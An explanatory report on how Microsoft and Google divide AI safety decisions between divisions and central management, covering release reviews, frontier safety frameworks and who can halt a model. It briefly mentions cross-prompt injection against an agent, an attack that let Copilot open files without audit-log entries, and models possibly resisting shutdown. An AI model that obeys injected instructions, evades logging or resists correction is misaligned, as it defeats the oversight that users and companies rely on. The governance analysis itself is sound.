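# Distributed safety responsibility and central oversight in AI developers with several divisions

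## How safety work is divided inside a large AI developer

Large AI developers such as Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon train general-purpose AI models and also sell products that run on them. These companies are made up of divisions, each with its own management and targets. The divisions typically include a research laboratory that trains the models, a cloud business that rents them to other companies, and one or more consumer product groups. The companies also have regional units, which are branches, subsidiaries or teams responsible for one country or group of countries.

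Safety work is everything the company does to keep a model from causing harm. Staff choose the training data, test the model for dangerous abilities, add filters, restrict who may use it, watch for misuse after release and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. No single team does all of this. Central management (the chief executive, the senior executives and the board) delegates much of it, giving divisions or regional units the right to make decisions it could have kept for itself. Delegating makes sense because the people who build a product usually know it best and a large company has far more products than its top managers can examine. But central management may then be unable to stop a dangerous step, or may not hear about it in time.

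### One model, from training to a regional launch

In a hypothetical company, the research division trains a new language model, the cloud division offers it to business customers, the consumer division puts it into a chat assistant, and a regional unit launches the assistant in Brazil. The table lists the main safety decisions in this process and the people who might make them.

| Step | Safety decisions | Who might decide |
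|---|---|---|
| Training | What to leave out of the training data; how often to test for dangerous abilities; whether to pause after a worrying result | The research lead, the head of the research division or a central safety group |
| Use inside the company | Which employees may use the unreleased model; what it may do without supervision | The research division, the security department or a central safety group |
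| Release of the model | Whether the test results are good enough; which safeguards must accompany the model | A review board in the research division, a company-wide board or the chief executive |
| Cloud service | Which customers get access; whether they may switch filters off; how to look for misuse | Product managers or safety staff in the cloud division |
| Consumer assistant | Age limits; whether the assistant remembers past conversations; how it responds to a user in distress | Product managers in the consumer division, with central reviewers for hard cases |
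| Launch in Brazil | Whether the safeguards work in Portuguese; what local law requires; when to launch | The regional manager, the consumer division or the legal department |
| After launch | Which incidents to report upwards; whether to withdraw the model from one product or from all | Anyone from a support team to the chief executive |

The imagined model goes through several release reviews, which are checks that a model or product must pass before the company makes it available. Real companies split the work similarly. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases, while other reviews cover the applications that use the models. Google also releases its models and products around the world in phases, to leave time for safety work on each language and region.

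Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar sequence for one image generator, MAI-Image-2. The developers filtered harmful material out of the training data and tested the finished model. Before Microsoft offered it to customers on Foundry, its cloud platform for AI, staff ran further tests and added more filters. Teams that put the model into consumer applications such as Bing Image Creator then added their own safeguards.

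California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, covers developers' internal use of their models, which is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* explains that large developers must describe how they assess risks and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

### Authority and visibility

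The person with the right to decide may have little influence on the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in information. A manager can always overrule a subordinate, but a manager who knows much less about the matter will usually approve the proposal for fear of choosing something worse. This is more likely when the manager is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Suppose the chief executive of the imagined company, who has formal authority, approves the model after reading a two-page summary from the research division. Whoever wrote the summary then has much of the real authority.

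Visibility is what central management knows about risks and events in the divisions, and how soon it finds out. It depends heavily on escalation, the passing of a warning or decision up to someone with more authority. Stop authority is the right to halt training, testing or release without needing anyone else's agreement. A safety team that can only recommend a delay does not have stop authority, even if management always takes its advice.

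Delegation can therefore fail in two ways that look much the same to an outsider. Suppose the assistant's filters miss many messages about self-harm in Portuguese. In the first kind of failure, a loss of authority, the central safety group reads the test results and objects, but the launch decision belongs to the consumer division, which goes ahead. In the second, a loss of visibility, the regional team finds the fault and records it in its own files, but nobody tells the central group, which could have blocked the launch with one message.

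The failures need different remedies, because a veto does nothing for people who never hear of the problem and better reporting does little for people who cannot act on it. One failure can also lead to the other. If Aghion and Tirole are right, a centre that stops learning what its divisions do will keep its formal veto but approve most of what it receives.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units, by researchers at Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH. They report that high-risk projects often had no single route for escalation, that units sometimes dealt with incidents after launch without telling the wider organisation, and that the group had a limited view of its total risk. They advise putting visibility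 before control, which means the group should first make sure it knows where its units use AI, how they evaluate it and who evaluates it.

That advice suits the company in the study, where typical systems recommended products or forecast sales and managers can usually correct a mistake afterwards. It is less convincing for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because harm on that scale may be irreversible. The study also relied on interviews and documents, without direct access to the systems or their code.

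### Four basic structures

A central safety function is a safety, risk or responsible-AI group that reports to top management rather than to a division. It can hold every division to the same standard, and no division head controls its members' careers. Its usual weakness is that a small group outside the product teams must learn about the products from the people it is checking, and launches wait while it does. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues give such bottlenecks as a reason to avoid a purely central model.

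Embedded safety staff work inside a division and report to its managers. They see the product early and can fix a fault long before a formal review. However, the manager who evaluates them may also have to meet the launch date. Standards can also diverge between divisions. In the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, some units included fairness measures in their tests, while others looked only at performance.

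Hub and spoke is a compromise in which a central group sets rules and reviews hard cases while embedded staff apply the rules. Many specialists seem to want a mixture of this kind. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports on a panel of 12 experts, half of whom agreed that companies should centralise the management of responsible AI ("RAI"). Nearly all of the 12 mentioned central management in their comments, and the article concludes that companies also need responsibility at project level. The structure is weakest at the point of referral, because the central group reviews only the hard cases that someone recognises and sends in. Microsoft explains in training material about its own hub and spoke that its "Responsible AI Champs" advise their teams in addition to their full-time jobs, and that their role is to inform decision-makers, not police them. People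 in that position may well miss a hard case, or hesitate to report a colleague's project.

The three lines are a division of work common in banking and other older industries. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the standard version and revised it in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the current wording. The first line is the managers and operational staff who are responsible for a risk and handle it day to day. The second line is specialists who advise them, monitor their work and challenge it. The third line is internal auditors, who check the whole arrangement and report to the board. The division is meant to prevent anyone from making the final judgement on their own work and to give the board a source of information other than management.

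Critics doubt that the lines stay as separate as the model requires. Schuett (2022) collects their objections in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which proposes the model for AI companies. Second-line staff may work too closely with profit-seeking colleagues and adopt their attitudes. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can create a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the others. In a 2015 survey, three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model reported that their organisations followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

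A company can combine these structures. In a hub-and-spoke company, for example, the hub can serve as the second line, with embedded staff in the first line.

### Frontier safety frameworks and the problem of a shared model

Many developers also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number had more than doubled that year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

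Most of these frameworks start from capability thresholds. OpenAI sets one at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It tests for that ability and commits to withhold any model that has it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a higher threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) quotes the law's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

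A developer that promises to halt needs someone with the authority to order it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, found that updated frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds, or truly independent audits. Some safety work also stays with the team that built the model. Under the Amazon framework that METR quotes, that team applies the safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

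Responsibility is easier to assign when products are separate. A manufacturer of refrigerators and jet engines can make each division responsible for its own product, because a faulty refrigerator does not affect the engines. A shared model's faults are present in every product that uses it, and their possible effects differ by product. Google says that risk depends on both a model's capabilities and the form in which people use it. Neither the research division nor the product divisions can therefore complete the assessment alone, because the research division does not know every future product and the product divisions did not train the model.

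In Microsoft's tests of MAI-Image-1, the predecessor of MAI-Image-2, the unfiltered model produced some harmful images in response to hostile prompts. The results were much better with filters on, and the developers later added more filters. A division that ran the same model behind weaker filters would be offering a more dangerous product, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

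Under this arrangement, each group can reasonably assume that another has dealt with the problem. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, following Helen Nissenbaum, call this the problem of "many hands". Warning signs are also spread across divisions. A few complaints to the cloud division, a few more about the assistant and one from Brazil may all have the same cause, but only someone who sees all of them is likely to notice. Withdrawing the model everywhere is harder too, because it takes revenue from divisions that have had no trouble with it.

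### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to an AI laboratory, a bank and an aircraft manufacturer, which makes their experiences easier to compare.

1. **Who could stop it?** The answer includes the person with the formal right and anyone else who could halt the work in practice. If nobody has ever used the right, it is hard to know whether it would hold against a division with a launch date to meet.
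2. **What did the centre know, and when?** Dates matter here. A warning that reaches the chief executive a week after the launch was of no use to the launch decision.
3. **To whom did the safety staff report?** This covers who set their pay, who could reassign them, and whether they had a route upwards that did not pass through the manager whose project they were questioning.
4. **What did the company change afterwards?** Companies seldom publish a frank account of their own failures, but their reforms give some indication of what management believed had gone wrong. New powers for a central group suggest a loss of authority, and new reporting channels a loss of visibility. The inference is uncertain, since companies also reorganise to save money or to satisfy a regulator.

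## Microsoft: central rules and reviews, with safety staff in every division

Microsoft organises its responsible AI work as a hub and spoke. The company has published its chain of responsibility, the number of reviews it carries out and the policy under which it would halt a dangerous model, but not how often a review stopped or changed a product.

### From the board to the product teams

The table follows the chain in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), with details from the company's customer guide, *Artificial Intelligence overview*. The description of the Senior Leadership Team's role comes from older Microsoft training material.

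| Level | Members | What they decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Members of the board | Oversee responsible AI policies and give guidance on them |
| Senior Leadership Team | Chief executive Satya Nadella and other top executives | Set the company's AI principles; make the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases |
| Responsible AI Council | Corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, led jointly by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer | Meet quarterly to oversee the programme and discuss its most difficult problems |
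| Office of Responsible AI | Specialists in policy, law and governance | Write company-wide rules, define who is responsible for what and review sensitive cases |
| Division leadership | A corporate vice president and a division lead | Put new policies into practice and connect the division to the Council |
| Responsible AI champions | Employees in product groups | Review impact assessments, advise developers and escalate difficult questions |

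The Office of Responsible AI reports to the board, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's IT division. That makes it a central safety function. The champions are much less independent because leaders of their own engineering or field teams nominate them. A manager can therefore help choose the person who will review the manager's projects.

The Council has a different weakness, which is that many of its vice presidents also run parts of the business that want to launch AI products. The vice presidents can order their own staff to carry out whatever the Council agrees, which a purely advisory committee could not do. But the Council meets only four times a year, while Microsoft reviews roughly 600 generative AI releases a quarter. It can shape policy, but most decisions about individual products must be made lower down.

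### Copilot Cowork's route to release

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as sending emails and arranging meetings in Microsoft 365, the company's office software. A team building a product like this must first register it in an internal workflow tool. The team enters a description, the division responsible and the champion who should review the project. Further requirements apply in some cases, such as when the team plans to release the product outside the company. The team then completes an impact assessment, which documents how it meets the company's rules, and the champion reviews it.

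The product then goes through a more thorough release assessment before launch. The developers describe the data the product will use, the harm it might cause and their safeguards. If the product uses generative AI or is a sensitive case, experts from the Office of Responsible AI, the security and privacy teams and other groups join the review.

Microsoft calls a product a Sensitive Use if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Cowork qualified because it can take a series of actions on a user's behalf. That ability is not among the three criteria, so the central reviewers apparently interpret them broadly when a technology is new. A product team that read only the criteria might not have referred an office assistant for review.

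The Sensitive Uses team identified Cowork's main risks together with the AI Red Team, a central group that attacks Microsoft's products to find weaknesses. One was cross-prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Others were harmful content, inaccurate work and prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. Cowork's developers then ran the tests themselves. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures and does not say what it compared the results with.

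The developers made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It can access only the data that the user can, and it refuses to evaluate an employee's performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

It is unclear how much the central review contributed. Microsoft does not say who approved the release or whether the reviewers demanded any of these safeguards. Cowork's developers may have planned all of them from the start.

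Copilot Health is a service that answers medical questions using a person's own health records. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and Microsoft first offered it only to selected adults in the United States, because its user research before the launch had covered that group. This was a sensible limit, but Microsoft again does not say whether the product team or the Office of Responsible AI proposed it.

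### How much the review figures reveal

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, or about ten per working day, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, or about nine a week. The Sensitive Uses team has handled just over 1,900 cases since 2019, about a quarter of them in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers.

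Microsoft does not say how many products its reviewers changed, delayed or refused. Reviewers do seem to refuse some, since the older training material mentions declining sensitive uses or limiting them. Without a count, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have real authority. A low refusal rate could mean that they correct problems early, or that they approve nearly everything.

Microsoft's own descriptions of the reviews also differ. In one passage its staff "assessed" the 2,500 releases, while in another the product teams submitted them "to receive guidance from experts". The difference matters because an assessor may be able to reject a release, which an adviser usually cannot do.

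Workload matters here too, if Aghion and Tirole are right about overloaded managers. Microsoft has responded by automating part of the sorting. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system assigns the product a risk level and a list of requirements. This should make referral to the centre more reliable, because product teams no longer have to recognise hard cases, though they do have to answer the questions accurately. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the process but does not report how often they find a mistake.

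Central testing is less common than central review. The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Unless single operations covered many products, most releases relied on tests by their own developers and on automated measurements.

### The rewritten Standard and the company-wide view

All these reviews apply the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. The company wrote it in 2019, revised it in 2022 and then added separate guidance as new kinds of AI appeared. In the past year it rewrote the whole document, consulting more than 80 employees from over 30 teams.

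The new version has core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements for particular situations. The core requirements differ for models, for platforms on which customers build AI systems and for finished applications. The first requirement in each case is to "know" the technology, which means working out which of its abilities or uses need extra checks. Scenario requirements cover, for example, frontier models and agents. One set, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, requires developers of chatbots that remember past conversations to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft can revise a scenario without rewriting the rest of the Standard.

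The Standard also has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. A new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own products and websites. Under this chapter, teams must check the supplier's documentation, assess the risks of their own use and record the application in a central register. They may not deploy it for a use that the company has restricted.

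The register is part of a wider effort to improve visibility. The workflow tool logs projects across the company. Microsoft is developing it and related tools to combine risk assessments, test results and incident data so that senior managers can follow trends. A central catalogue gives divisions the same names for dozens of risks, which makes it easier to recognise when complaints about two products have the same cause. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues advised decentralised companies to start with this kind of shared information, though Microsoft has combined it with mandatory reviews.

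A fault in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, shows why one record may not be enough. Researchers outside the company found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, the main record of who did what in Microsoft 365. The central team therefore could not have relied on that log to find an attack. A second logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and repaired it.

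### Who can halt a frontier model

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers its most capable models. Under it, staff test a model during and after its initial training, after later training that refines its behaviour, and before deployment. They repeat the tests at least every six months. The tests begin with general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well enough goes on to a deeper assessment, where staff rate its dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. For example, they rate autonomy as high if the model can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days.

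Microsoft promises not to deploy a model with a high or critical rating until safeguards reduce the risk to medium or below. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it will pause development as well as deployment.

The executive officers in charge of AI governance "or their delegates" make the final decision on deployment. They receive the test results with a recommendation that the model is safe enough to release, and must judge whether staff prepared the case in good faith. Microsoft does not say who may act as a delegate. The published rules do not exclude an executive from the division that built the model, who would be a poor choice. The rules also do not give any safety team the right to halt training on its own authority.

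Microsoft has some independent checks. Experts outside the development team decide whether to bring in external evaluators. Internal auditors and the board oversee the framework, and employees can report concerns anonymously. Microsoft has also obtained certification for several major products under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). Certification is evidence that a company has a working management process, but it is weaker evidence of whether that process would stop a profitable launch.

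The promise to pause is also incomplete. In February 2026 Microsoft added two capabilities to the framework, harmful manipulation and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down). It has not yet set a threshold for either, so it is unclear what result would require the company to pause.

### The ethics team that Microsoft cut in 2023

On 6 March 2023, Microsoft dissolved the ethics and society team in its Cognition group, which researched and built AI services, according to the news summary *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. Mackie (2023) reports in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* that the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. Microsoft later moved many of them to other parts of the company before dissolving the team. It kept its Office of Responsible AI.

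The ethics team had helped product developers apply the central office's principles. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, a former member told reporters that developers would read the principles and not know how they applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It had also warned the company about possible misuse of OpenAI's technology.

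Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the story, reports that, according to current and former employees, the company no longer had a dedicated team to connect its principles to product design. Mackie, summarizing that reporting, attributes the closure largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. If this is accurate, it matters for the present structure because Scott co-leads the Responsible AI Council. A safety team whose work delays a launch may have trouble appealing to an executive who wants the launch sooner, even if that executive also cares about safety.

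Microsoft praised the team's work and defended its closure. According to Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, the company argued that product teams now had their own people responsible for applying the principles. The closure came during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs, so it was not necessarily a judgement on ethics work.

The argument has some force, because a single team of 30 could not have advised every product group in a company of Microsoft's size, and staff inside a group may learn of a problem sooner. But the team had specialists whose main job was to interpret the rules, while the champions have other full-time jobs. The central office kept its formal authority after the cut but may have lost influence over products and some of its knowledge of them. An early test of GPT-4 in India, discussed later with other regional units, raises similar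 doubts. The company has since added training, engineering guidance and the workflow tool, which could replace much of what the team did, although Microsoft has published no comparison.

### A division writes its own code of conduct

The second test of the structure came from Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own MAI models. For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited the size of the models it could train and barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Fortune (2025) reported that when those limits ended, Microsoft AI set up a team under its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to work on what it calls "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft had relied heavily on OpenAI's frontier models, but now one of its own divisions intended to build them.

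In September 2026 the division published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. The division invited comments for six weeks and planned to publish a revised version by the end of the year and use it in training from 2027. It has not trained its current models on the code.

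Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) summarises the code's main provisions. A model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. It may not seek more access than its task allows or hide its actions from human auditors. It must follow the code first, then the policies of the organisation operating it, and then the user's instructions. Operators can adjust a model's behaviour, but they cannot remove the requirements for human control or bans such as the one on helping with biological weapons.

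Microsoft intends the code to work alongside the Responsible AI Standard and, where it applies, the Frontier Governance Framework, without replacing the company's safety, legal or governance processes, according to Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026). The Standard sets out how employees should build and review a product, while the code describes how the model should behave. The code also directs models to discourage emotional dependence, and the Sensitive Interactions Policy likewise requires product teams to guard against it.

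The main criticism, made by Hennis (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, is that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not the models from other developers that Microsoft hosts. Many Microsoft applications can combine both kinds, so two features of the same assistant might use models trained under different principles, and customers may not notice. The corporate Standard still applies to the whole application, so the Office of Responsible AI would have to make sure that the difference did no harm.

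The code could also give one division some control over another's products. If the Microsoft 365 group builds a product on an MAI model, it would presumably count as an operator and could not switch off restrictions that Microsoft AI had trained into the model. This seems desirable for the bans on weapons and other serious harms, but someone above both divisions would need to settle disputes over less clear rules.

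Exceptions are likely to cause disputes between Microsoft AI and the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft AI accepts that some authorised customers, for example in national security or defensive hacking, may need abilities that the ordinary settings do not allow. Custom systems for these customers may also go to the Office of Responsible AI as Sensitive Uses, so Microsoft will need to specify which of the two makes the final decision.

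Microsoft AI is also building its own tests. The first set covers 15 behaviours, including openness and support for human autonomy, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The division admits that some of these behaviours may conflict and that there is not yet a settled way to measure human wellbeing. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the division used its consultation to ask where the code's language was too loose to evaluate. The division already had a separate testing platform for its image models, and this supplements the central tests.

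The division's code lists what a model must do when someone tries to correct it or shut it down, but the corporate framework still has no threshold for loss of control. The code alone cannot fill that gap, because a model may follow the rules in every test and still be capable of resisting shutdown. Microsoft would have to decide in the framework how much of that capability is too much.

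## Google: one division approves the model, others approve the products

Microsoft reviews its models and products under a single company-wide Standard, while Google approves models and products separately. Google DeepMind, the division that trains the Gemini models, also approves their release. Each product that uses a model then goes through its own release review.

### Who decides and who advises

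According to Google's February 2026 progress report, a Google DeepMind forum called Launch Review approves model releases. Applications go through "launch infrastructure" (internal systems for managing launches and tracking safety tests), central reviews by risk experts, and forums that deal only with applications.

Google says that these experts and forums review applications, but does not say that they approve them. According to Google's earlier *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI made the launch decisions after studying the test results and safeguards. Google did not name these executives or say which part of the company they worked for. If they belong to the product divisions, the person who approves a product may also have to meet its sales targets.

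Several councils work alongside these reviews, including three with "AGI" or "safety" in their names. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

| Body | Known members | Power, as Google describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum (Google DeepMind) | Not published | Decides on model releases |
| Application reviews | Central risk experts; executives | Executives decide on launches; the experts' power to refuse is unclear |
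| Responsibility and Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Led in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, the division's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility | Mostly advises; could approve some safety plans in 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind) | Led in 2025 by Shane Legg, the division's co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Mostly advises; could approve some safety plans in 2025 |
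| Trust & Compliance Council (Google) | Not published | Could approve some safety plans in 2025; present role unclear |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company | Advises management and the board |

The Responsibility and Safety Council's role is the hardest to determine. In a filing to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Google (2025) called it Google DeepMind's "governance body" and said that its decisions "inform releases", which may not include the power to block them. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, described the council as an internal review group that evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles and advises research and product teams. Google's 2026 account of its governance forums mentions neither this council nor the AGI Safety Council. The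 two councils may now prepare cases for Launch Review, or that forum may have taken over some of their work.

Some members of the AGI Futures Council could presumably stop a release in their other jobs, but the council itself only makes recommendations. It deals with long-term subjects such as international standards and the benefits of AGI. It is therefore a poor substitute for a central body that examines each model before release.

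This leaves the most important technical decision with the division that built the model. A good argument for this is that Google DeepMind's staff know the model best and that, if Aghion and Tirole are right, a distant central committee would probably approve whatever the staff recommended. But the members of a forum inside the division may also want to release the model before a competitor does. Google has not published the forum's membership, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone from elsewhere in the company has a vote.

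### What the product reviews add

Some safeguards are built into a product rather than the model. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in its Chrome browser, the developers added a second model that blocks actions the user did not intend. They also restricted the agent to data related to its task and required confirmation before it buys anything or posts on social media.

Google also sets launch requirements by type of product. An application that generates audio or video must include a reliable way to identify its output as AI-made, such as Google's SynthID watermark. An application for minors may need parental controls.

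Some of the work lets the centre see across divisions. In its OECD filing, Google says that it tests whether a known risk in one application has appeared in others, and that it is investing in central records of where models and their data come from. The Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for ways to make Google's AI produce harmful material, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google does not say how many of them delayed or changed a launch, so the figure, like Microsoft's count of reviews, is a poor measure of authority.

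### Moving the responsible-AI staff

Google has also changed where its responsible-AI specialists work. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a team in Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. A year later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in a memo to staff that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would also move to Google DeepMind, because he wanted them closer to the people who build the models. Google placed other responsibility teams in its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in AI testing.

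The moves roughly match how approvals were later split, with model specialists in the model division and a central group that can work across products. They also made the specialists from Google Research embedded safety staff, who work in the division whose models they assess rather than at some distance from it. Pichai presented the wider reorganisation as a way to simplify the company and work faster, so it was not purely a safety reform.

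### How Google assesses a frontier model

Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. It covers misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the dangers of models that speed up AI research or undermine human control.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a "critical capability level" when it could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. "Tracked capability levels", which are new in version 3.1, are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

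A new model goes through the following process.

1. Staff test it for specific dangerous abilities before its first release outside Google. For later versions, they first check whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion, and repeat the full assessment only if it has.
2. If the results cross an alert threshold, set a little below the critical level, staff work out how close the model is to that level and write a response plan. They consult internal and external experts "as needed".
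3. Staff add safeguards, test them and assess the risk that remains. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
4. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Until it does, Google may not release a model that has reached either kind of threshold, except under the rule for small releases described below.

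Google does not say which team carries out the first three steps, or who belongs to the governance function in the fourth. Who makes that last decision matters because the criteria leave them a great deal of discretion. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, and whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker protection. A competitor's less protected release could therefore make Google's easier to approve. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

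Google lets small external releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, skip the capability assessment. The governance function must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This is sensible, since a release that would be safe even in the worst case doesn't need a test to prove it. However, the people deciding may have to judge the worst case without the test results that would show how bad it is. Google also defines a low-risk release by its small scale and restricted access, but sets no maximum number of users and no limit on what the model may do for them.

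The release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most recent flagship model, shows how much can depend on these definitions. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google released the model only to a limited group. The first users were cybersecurity specialists, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, and Google planned to give trusted defenders a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Such a release might count as low-risk because it is small and private, even though its users get more dangerous abilities than the public would. There is no evidence that Google used the exemption, and it may well have finished the full assessment first.

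By then, thousands of Google employees were using Argon. Under version 3.1, the misuse safeguards are required only for external releases. Google relies on background checks and access controls to deal with misuse by its staff. For models that reach the thresholds on AI research and loss of control, the governance function must also approve "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research.

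The previous version of the framework, 3.0, extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models at the critical level for AI research, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The test is now what employees do with the model, not how many of them use it. The new test better reflects risk, because ten people automating research may be more of a concern than thousands writing emails. It is also harder to apply centrally, because central reviewers can easily count users but have to rely on divisions to describe their projects accurately.

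### The governance section

The governance section of version 3.1 is three sentences long and does not name any person or committee. In it, Google says that it has a comprehensive internal structure, clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", and escalation procedures for legal, compliance and safety reviews.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would review and approve response plans. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how Google was applying the framework. The framework used the wording "such as" and "and/or", so Google had not promised that any particular council would see a given plan. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, dropped the governance section and referred instead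 to an "appropriate governance function". Two months later, an outside rating in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) still had to take the councils' names from version 2.0.

In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, makes the same criticism of the current text. The researcher welcomes the new thresholds and stronger security, but finds that Google does not explain how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The researcher also notes that the text now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This could mean that the parent company has taken more responsibility for the framework, or it could be an editorial change.

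Google does not say whether the governance function is the Launch Review forum described in the progress report. The forum may fill that role for model releases, but the function must also approve high-risk internal uses. These are not launches, so a different group might handle them.

The omission may be reasonable, since committees change their names and a company might not want to revise a public policy each time. Regulators may also receive more detail than the public, for example under the EU rules on responsibility. But Google has not published a description of each body's powers either, which would go out of date more slowly than a list of members.

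Version 3.1 also lacks a sentence from version 2.0 under which the response plan could put deployment or further development "on hold" if the available safeguards were not good enough. It still makes external release depend on approval, but it does not mention a hold on development. A model that reaches a misuse threshold may remain in development without the safeguards meant for public users, provided that Google considers its security adequate. Someone at Google can surely stop a training run, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework who that is or whether a safety team could do it without first persuading the head of the division.

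### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model so far. It did not publish a model card, which normally summarises a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

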